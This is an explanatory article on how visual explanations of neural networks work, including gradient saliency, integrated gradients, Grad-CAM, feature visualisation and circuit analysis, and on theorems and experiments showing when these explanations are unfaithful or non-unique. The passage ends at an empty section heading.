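# When Visualisation Explains a Neural Network's Decisions and When It Does Not

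## What visual explanations show and what faithfulness means

A neural network classifies images through a long series of arithmetic operations. The millions of numbers that control this arithmetic, called weights, are learned from labelled examples rather than chosen by a programmer. Reading the weights does not reveal why the network labelled a photograph "gazelle". Researchers therefore produce visual explanations, such as heatmaps laid over the photograph, synthetic images that strongly activate one part of the network, displays of attention, and lists of learned features. Many of these look convincing, but that does not show that they match the network's arithmetic, which is harder to establish.

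### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. In a convolutional network, the type behind most work on image heatmaps, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across these numbers. At each position the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, give a general formula, which for a filter that moves one pixel at a time comes to

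$$c_{i,j,o} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{h,w,u} \theta_{h,w,u,o}\, f_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u}\Big)$$

where $f$ is the layer's input, $\theta$ holds the weights, $(i,j)$ is the position, $u$ runs over the input's channels and $o$ picks out the filter. The grid of results from one filter is a channel, or feature map, and the next layer treats all the channels together as its input.

A unit is one neuron (one entry in such a grid) or one whole channel. Its activation is the number it produces for a given input; for a channel, researchers usually average over positions. The final layer produces a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c}/\sum_k e^{S_k}$. Explanations usually target the score, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

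The gradient of $S_c$ is a list with one entry per input number. Each entry measures how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly and the others stayed the same. Backpropagation computes the list in one pass from output to input. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, whereas an explanation keeps the weights fixed and treats the image as the variable.

### Explanations of one decision

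People use an attribution method to ask which parts of this input contributed to this output. The methods disagree about what "contributed" means, and the plain gradient embodies the simplest reading:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient as an explanation by noting that a linear function approximates the score near a given image, and that the gradient gives that function's weights. To draw the map, they took the gradient's absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

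The gradient measures where a tiny change would move the score most, which can differ considerably from what produced the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the function's only input gets no credit, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

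Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the value of the input itself:

$$\phi_i(x) = x_i \,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

If the score is a weighted sum, this product is exactly the amount that input $i$ adds to it. In the flat region above, it fails just as the plain gradient does, since $2 \times 0 = 0$. Multiplying by the input also creates a new problem. As Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*, if black is encoded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the network relies on it.

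Sundararajan and colleagues' answer to the flat region was integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline $x'$ to stand for the absence of information, often an all-black image, and accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output being studied. In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½ and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$, the full rise in $F$. The attributions always add up to the total change, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

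How the total splits between inputs still depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, illustrates this with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each input ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first input 0 and the second input 1. Both results are valid, but they compare the same output with different starting points. Readers cannot tell which comparison a heatmap shows unless its baseline is reported.

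SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation both modify the plain gradient. For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues make noisy copies of the image, typically about 50, compute a gradient map for each and average the maps. They reasoned that gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to people, so a local average should be more meaningful than the gradient at a single point. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. In guided backpropagation, Springenberg and colleagues also block it wherever the backward signal is negative, which discards everything that would lower the activation of the unit being studied. The resulting maps are sharper but, as they acknowledge, are no longer true gradients.

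Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works on the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Write $A^k$ for that layer's $k$-th feature map and $Z$ for its number of positions. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

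For the networks in the original paper, Grad-CAM produces a grid of about 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the photograph. The stretching creates Grad-CAM's typical soft blobs, whose smooth edges carry no information about individual pixels.

Occlusion needs no gradient. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The score for a patch is the output on the original image minus the output with the patch covered, so here too someone has to choose what replaces the missing content, such as grey, black or a blurred version of the patch.

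The same explanation method can produce different pictures depending on how its values are drawn. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have much higher gradients than the rest, and that without a cap on these values a map may be almost entirely black. Whether the map shows absolute values or keeps the signs also changes the picture.

Attention weights come from transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text, or patches of an image), and in each attention head every token $i$ collects information from the others. Its weight on token $j$ is the softmax over $j$ of $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the network computes from the two tokens. The weights for each token add up to 1, which makes them easy to draw as a heatmap. The heatmap shows the proportions in which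 one head mixed its inputs. A large model has many layers with many heads each, and the heatmap does not show what the later layers did with the mixture.

### Explanations of one unit

Everything so far concerns one input and one output. Feature visualisation starts from a unit and asks what kind of input it responds to in general. It is a maximisation over images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a_u(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

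where $a_u$ is the unit's activation, $R$ penalises unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure starts from noise or a blank image and follows the gradient uphill, changing pixels and leaving the weights alone. Simonyan and colleagues did this for class scores, with the sum of squared pixel values as the penalty.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), which compares many ways of generating images that maximise a unit's activation, reports that maximisation without any constraint produces an image full of high-frequency noise that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Researchers suppress the noise by penalising fine detail, by requiring that the image still activate the unit after small shifts and rotations, or by searching only among the outputs of a second network that generates realistic pictures. Images made with a generator look best,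 but it is unclear which parts of them come from the unit and which from the generator.

Top-activating examples are real images or texts rather than synthesised ones. Researchers run a dataset through the network and display the inputs to which a unit responds most strongly. These inputs may share features that do not drive the unit but tend to occur together with whatever does.

Some units do not fit any single description. *Feature Visualization* shows one, in the network GoogLeNet, that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A common hypothesis is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several units. Two units can hold three features if the directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the readout for each of the others is −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. The scheme works as long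 as few features are active at once, but a single unit then helps represent several unrelated features.

Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo the mixing. A second, smaller model takes an activation vector $a$, computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e)$ with far more entries than $a$ has, and reconstructs $a$ as $\hat a = W_d h + b_d$. In the basic version, training minimises $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$, which favours accurate reconstruction and keeps most entries of $h$ at zero. Each entry of $h$ is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at its top-activating examples. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, that this establishes one sparse description of the activations but not that it is the only one. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers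 credit with one behaviour, usually because disabling the subset changes the behaviour.

People easily mistake an explanation of a unit for an explanation of a decision. A synthetic image full of dog fur may show what a unit responds to, but it does not show that the unit mattered when the network labelled a particular photograph. A heatmap over a dog's head has the opposite limitation, because it marks a location without showing whether the network used the fur, the eyes or the shape of the ears.

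### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Much of the earlier literature had conflated the two.

A toy classifier shows that a heatmap can look convincing without being faithful. Let $x_1 = 1$ if a photograph contains the shape of a cow and $x_2 = 1$ if it contains grass, and let the score for "cow" be $0 \cdot x_1 + 3 \cdot x_2$. A cow in a meadow scores 3. A faithful heatmap assigns all 3 points to the grass, because removing the grass lowers the score to 0, while removing the cow leaves it at 3. Someone judging by eye would reject that heatmap as a malfunction and accept one that assigns the points to the cow. They would then trust a classifier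 that cannot recognise a cow on a beach.

Trained models behave like this too. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also mark the leaf, and they caution that context can contribute to a prediction. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer multiple-choice reading questions with 65.7 per cent accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer in 64.0 per cent of cases. For many of those answers, a heatmap that gave almost no weight to the question would seem absurd to a reader but could still be faithful.

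Human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Much of the early work relied on approval because it was the measure available. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, a criterion that favours the false cow map. Later tests on networks with random weights showed how badly visual appeal can mislead. Usefulness does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

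The harm an unfaithful visual explanation can do depends on who relies on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than no explanation.

No explanation short enough to read can be perfectly faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model. Any shorter account loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it diverges from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input but not others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)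 adopts this graded view and adds that a check is worthless unless it could have refuted the explanation.

### Three uses of a picture

How faithful an explanation must be depends on how it is used. The least demanding use is to suggest a hypothesis, because a misleading explanation then wastes only the time spent checking it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and it reached only 82 per cent accuracy on their test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. The team checked the training data and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women, which made this likely. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network scored 90 per cent on a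 more balanced test set.

Confirming a hypothesis takes more evidence than a visual explanation provides. In the doctor and nurse case, the maps only told the team where to look, and the support came from counting the training images and retraining the model. Even the retraining leaves some doubt, because the new pictures differ from the old ones in more than gender. Changing only the hairstyle in a photograph would be a more direct test. Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence with a ladder from the theory of causation, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activations in some layer predict refusal, that shows an association. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim, about what would have happened on one particular prompt under a different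 activation, is a rung higher still. Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a claim on a higher one.

The most demanding use of heatmaps is to certify that a model has no flaw of a given kind. This claim covers every input the model will receive, including those without heatmaps. To certify from heatmaps that the retrained network is free of gender bias, an auditor would need maps that reliably show the bias whenever it is present, and photographs varied enough to trigger it. The auditor would also need to distinguish between features within the highlighted region, but a Grad-CAM highlight over a nurse's head looks the same whether the network used the length of the hair or the cap.

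## What can be proved about attribution scores and circuits

An auditor who wants to certify a network from its heatmaps needs a guarantee that the heatmaps reflect what the network does. Whether a method provides one is partly a mathematical question. Researchers can often settle it without training a network, by constructing two models that behave identically but receive different explanations, or two that behave differently but receive the same explanation.

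### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared models that behave identically. A linear model makes their argument easy to follow. Let the weights be (2, 1) and the input (1, 3). The output is 5, and gradient times input credits the first feature with 2 and the second with 3. Now suppose that the data arrive in a different encoding, in which the first feature is always larger by 4. A bias of −8, a constant added to the weighted sum, cancels the difference:

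$$f_1(1,3) = 2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3 = 5, \qquad f_2(5,3) = 2\cdot 5 + 1\cdot 3 - 8 = 5$$

The two models have the same weights and agree on every pair of corresponding inputs, but gradient times input now gives (10, 3). The first feature used to get less credit than the second and now gets more than three times as much as the second, although the decision has not changed. The scores also add up to 13 instead of 5, because the method assigns nothing to the bias.

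The same construction works for deep networks, since only the first layer receives the input directly. If every input moves by a fixed vector $m$, subtracting $w \cdot m$ from the bias of each first-layer unit with weights $w$ restores the unit's old value, so the later layers' outputs do not change. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a three-layer network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3 per cent accurate. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced the same heatmaps for both versions. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different heatmaps for the two versions. SmoothGrad produced the same heatmaps only when the method it was averaging did.

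MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. Gradient times input always gives a score of zero to a pixel encoded as zero, so it cannot highlight the background in the first encoding or the fully white pixels of the digit in the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros compares the digit with a black image in the first encoding and with a white image in the second.

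One reply to this argument is to shift the baseline along with the data. In the linear example, the baseline (0, 0) becomes (4, 0). For a linear model, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the input's distance from the baseline, so the scores are $2 \times (5-4) = 2$ and $1 \times (3-0) = 3$, as before. On MNIST, Kindermans and colleagues likewise found that the two heatmaps matched when they filled the baseline with the dataset's lowest pixel value, which changes from 0 to −1 with the encoding.

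The reply is correct, but it requires a baseline that follows the shift exactly. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image, a uniform black baseline no longer compensated for the shift, and the checkerboard showed up in the heatmap. They also found a shift that makes gradient times input display any chosen picture. If $s$ is the desired heatmap and $g$ the gradient, the shift $m = s/g - x$ turns the input $x$ into $s/g$, and multiplying by the gradient gives $s$. They capped the shift at 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, and the heatmap showed a hand-drawn cat. Integrated gradients also showed the cat, with both a black and a zero baseline, while the network's predictions stayed the same.

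Anyone who knows how the data were prepared can undo such a shift. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence against integrated gradients, though it is another reason to report the baseline. Sarpong and Commey extend this argument to every method of this kind, because each defines importance through some choice that the network does not determine. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

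### Scores that add up correctly and still mislead

A well-chosen baseline might still make the scores dependable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods it does not. The family consists of the methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies, here takes a form that also allows a whole distribution $\mu$ of baseline inputs:

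$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Linearity concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature: $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. In such a model, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the entire model. SHAP is the best-known method with both properties besides integrated gradients. It reveals the features one at a time, fills in the hidden ones from background data, and averages each feature's effect on the output over all orders. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input). It also does not cover Grad-CAM, whose scores do not add up to a difference in output.

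The theorem is about users who want to predict how the model will respond to a small change in one feature. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would make approval more likely. A hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease. Bilodeau and colleagues treat each of these questions as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with this feature". The user has to choose between the hypotheses using only the attribution scores.

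The difficulty arises even for a function $f$ of one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness fixes the feature's score at $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of how $f$ behaves near 1.

| Model | Score at $x = 1$ | Behaviour near $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | rises |
| $2x$ up to ½, then 1 | 1 | flat |
| $3x$ up to ½, then $2 - x$ | 1 | falls |
| $-x$ up to ½, then $x - 1$ | 0 | rises |

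A feature can score 1 in a model whose output rises with it, one that ignores small changes to it, or one whose output falls, and it can score 0 in a model that responds just as steeply as the rising one. Linearity extends the example to many features, because in a model that uses only one of them, that feature's score reduces to the one-feature case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Their construction needs a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to vary outside that neighbourhood. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, since they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

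A decision rule that depends only on the scores must therefore treat a rising and a falling model alike. Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity the rate at which it correctly stays with the first, both taken over the least favourable models. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than a coin toss. People do read scores in the way the theorem warns against. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero, the quantity SHAP estimates, to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

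The plain gradient does better when the question is only about small enough changes to the input. It then separates the features that affect the output from those that don't, without error. It is still not an all-purpose explanation, because in flat regions it misses features that matter for larger changes.

### From the worst case to a given network

Surveys sometimes state the theorem too broadly. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the requirements involved, but satisfying them does not help answer the user's question. The theorem rules out a guarantee across a broad class of models, including many that no training run would ever produce, so it does not show that either method fails on a particular network. If the user knows that the model is linear,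 integrated gradients answers the question perfectly. A comparable theorem limits what maximising images can reveal about a unit, but it also allows for success in individual cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues examined how often the scores mislead in practice, starting with very simple models of the form $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is centred on zero with a variance between ½ and 1, the sign of the score at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of these models. They then trained ten ordinary networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME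 sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

In the image experiment, each "feature" was a single pixel, and the team sampled ten pixels per test. Hardly anyone uses a heatmap to predict the effect of changing one pixel. A heatmap could fail this test and still correctly show that a region matters as a whole, which would take a different experiment to check. This limitation does not apply to the tabular data, where a single feature, such as an item in a credit application, is exactly what a user would ask about.

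Bilodeau and colleagues recommend fixing one concrete question and answering it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one can set the feature to random values within the range of interest and conclude that it matters if the output moves in at least one run. This procedure never raises a false alarm, since a feature that the model ignores cannot move the output. The probability of detecting a real dependence with $n$ runs is

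$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the width of the range, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that counts, and $L$ is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, each run has a 40 per cent chance of success, so five runs detect the dependence 92 per cent of the time.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, because a random trial must find suitable values for all of them at once. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for a small image classifier, but not for every pixel of every image. A tight value of $L$ is also hard to obtain for a large network, so the detection rate is harder to guarantee than the absence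 of false alarms.

### Counting the circuits that fit

Researchers who study circuits look inside the network instead of summarising its output, but their usual test may not pick out a single circuit. They check whether a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour when they switch off everything outside it, and other circuits may also pass. When several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well, statisticians call the problem non-identifiability, and more data of the same kind will not resolve it.

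Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then searched for circuits that computed the function without error, and listed the consistent ways of reading each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR. One XOR network had 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. In total, more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation matched the network's behaviour perfectly.

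Some of this freedom can be mere relabelling. If a researcher calls a unit's high value "false" instead of "true", an OR gate becomes a NOR gate and the next gate changes to compensate, but the arithmetic stays the same. Two circuits that run through different units, however, differ in more than their labels.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and searching the network for places where its intermediate steps might be located. They tested each proposed mapping between algorithm and network by copying an internal activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In the XOR network, 159 mappings passed perfectly. The number of competing explanations grew with the size of the network, and in a test on MNIST digits the team found 3,209 circuits.

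XOR has only four possible inputs, so a network trained on richer data might allow fewer rival explanations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, three models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to the intermediate one, in this example from Scar to Simba. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

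Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all questions and models, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model had only a slight preference for the correct answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two after seeing some of the results.

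These subsets are not complete circuits, and part of the effect came from disruption alone, since copying activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably. Still, the result partly answers the objection about toy networks, because it shows that rival explanations also occur in models trained on ordinary text. They were not found for every question, and the search covered only 12 preselected neurons in each case.

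### Better interventions

One reply to these counts is that the tests were too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper that treats explanations as statistical estimates, gives a small example where a stronger test settles the matter. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$, and there are two paths to it, one through $A$ and one through $B$.

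With $B$ switched off, the circuit consisting of $A$ alone still gives the right output for every input. The same is true of $B$ alone and of both together, so three circuits fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only the third, which is the complete description. No general preference for simplicity can decide between $A$ and $B$, because swapping them changes nothing about the network.

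Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the network output 1. The circuit with $B$ alone leaves $A$ out, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with $A$ alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. More generally, as long as some candidate matches the network exactly, additional interventions can only shrink the set of candidates that fit. Until someone carries them out, the accurate finding is that either path suffices.

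In the example, it is easy to see which intervention to try. In a large network, a backup path may become active only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the right interventions is an open problem. Interventions alone also do not ensure a unique answer, since the 159 mappings in the XOR network had passed an intervention test.

Such tests can still rule out an interpretation. In another experiment, Yavuz had a small model answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the answer hardly changed, because the values were nearly the same for every question.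 The model needed these neurons, but as far as the tests could tell, they did not carry information about the capital in question that the model used to distinguish, for example, Paris from Stockholm.

### Assumptions that make an answer unique

Researchers can also narrow the set by assuming more about the network or the data. One example is steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make its tone more formal. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that behaviour alone does not determine such a direction, because many different interventions have indistinguishable effects. In experiments, perturbations at right angles to the original direction worked almost as well. The paper also shows that the direction can be recovered under further conditions, such as sparsity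 or statistical independence, or if it has to work across several environments.

Joshi and colleagues prove a comparable positive result for sparse shift autoencoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in an unknown set of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. This is acceptable for most users, since it does not matter whether "sentiment" is the third feature or the tenth. A more serious limit is that the method cannot separate concepts that always change together in the pairs. If sentiment and topic always do, a researcher who labels the resulting feature "sentiment" would be wrong even though the theorem holds.

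*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives conditions under which a description of a network's internal dynamics is unique up to a change of coordinates. Sparse autoencoders are known to learn different features from one training run to the next. The paper attributes this to a training objective that omits one of those conditions, and proposes adding a penalty to correct it. As with the other positive results, the guarantee depends on how well the network meets the conditions.

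Two other papers from 2026 give guarantees about a particular circuit, though not that it is unique. Standard circuit discovery checks a circuit on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. It can also prove that the agreement holds under a range of changes to the activations outside the circuit, or that the circuit is minimal in a specified sense. In experiments on vision models, the resulting circuits had substantially stronger guarantees than those from standard methods. Circuit discovery can also produce a substantially different circuit when a few example images are exchanged for equivalent ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the circuit's structure stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

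The example with two paths shows why it matters which certificate a circuit has. The circuit with $A$ alone and the circuit with $B$ alone each agree with the network on every input, so both would earn a certificate of agreement over inputs, but neither would earn one that also covers the case where the excluded unit is 1 and the input is 0.

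## What the strongest examples of a unit leave out

Feature visualisations and top-activating examples both show inputs that bring a unit close to its maximum activation. They reveal little about how the unit responds to most inputs, which activate it far less.

Suppose the activations of two units depend only on a number $x$ between 0 and 1. The first unit computes $x$ and the second computes $x^{20}$. Both increase from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so a search for the inputs with the weakest and strongest responses returns the same result for both. At $x = 0.9$, however, the first unit gives 0.90 and the second gives about 0.12. The second unit hardly responds to anything but a near-perfect match, while the first also responds to partial matches.

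### What the extremes guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved that a user can infer little about a unit from its extremes alone. They assume that feature visualisation works perfectly and gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the two activation values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user may then choose any rule to turn this information into a prediction $D(x)$ of the unit's activation on every other image $x$.

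One such rule is to predict the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image, which can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For any unit and any rule, there is a unit $f'$ with the same extremes for which

$$\max_x \, |f'(x) - D(x)| \ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For example, at $x = 0.99$, the function $x$ gives 0.99 and $x^{1000}$ gives less than 0.0001. A user who sees only the extremes must make the same prediction for both functions, so the prediction will be wrong by almost ½ for at least one of them.

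Knowing more about the unit could rule out $f'$, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis for increasingly restricted classes of functions. They also made the task easier by asking only whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its activation, even roughly? | Can the user tell which extreme is closer? |
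|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is part of a network trained to fit data | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
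| It is a multiple of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions $x$ and $x^{20}$ are both monotonic and convex, so neither property distinguishes them. The failure for weighted sums is more surprising, since these are the simplest models in common use. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), so the extremes do not show which input matters more. Yet at (1, 0) the first sum gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. With only one input, the extremes are enough, because two points determine a straight line.

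This is a worst-case result, like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on attribution scores. A rule fails if it is badly wrong on a single image, even one that no camera would produce. The result also assumes that the user sees only the extremes, whereas a researcher can look at photographs from the whole range of a unit's activation. It therefore does not establish how often visualisations mislead people about the units that training produces.

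### How a network processes its own visualisations

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. They visualised units in its last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so researchers know in advance what it should respond to. If the visualisation of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

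They compared two images at a given layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's activations for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

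The visualisations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the network processed a synthetic cat no more like a photograph of a cat than like a photograph of a pizza. The similarity increased only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Some of this mismatch may be harmless, because early layers respond to edges and textures, which a synthetic image need not share with a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but the mismatch continues into the middle layers, which researchers describe as responding to parts of objects. The increase in similarity near the end of the network is only weakly reassuring, because the procedure adjusts the image specifically to activate a unit in the last layer.

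However, the correlation covers a whole layer at once, so a visualisation could activate the few units that matter most for cats and still rank the hundreds of others differently. The experiment also tested only class units, so it gives no direct evidence about visualisations of units in earlier layers, which have fewer layers below them. It is also a sanity check, so a method could pass it and still be unfaithful.

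Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is suitable for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. They recommend always combining it with other methods, such as real examples from the dataset. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so the visualisations are unreliable evidence for an outside auditor.

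### Different datasets, different meanings

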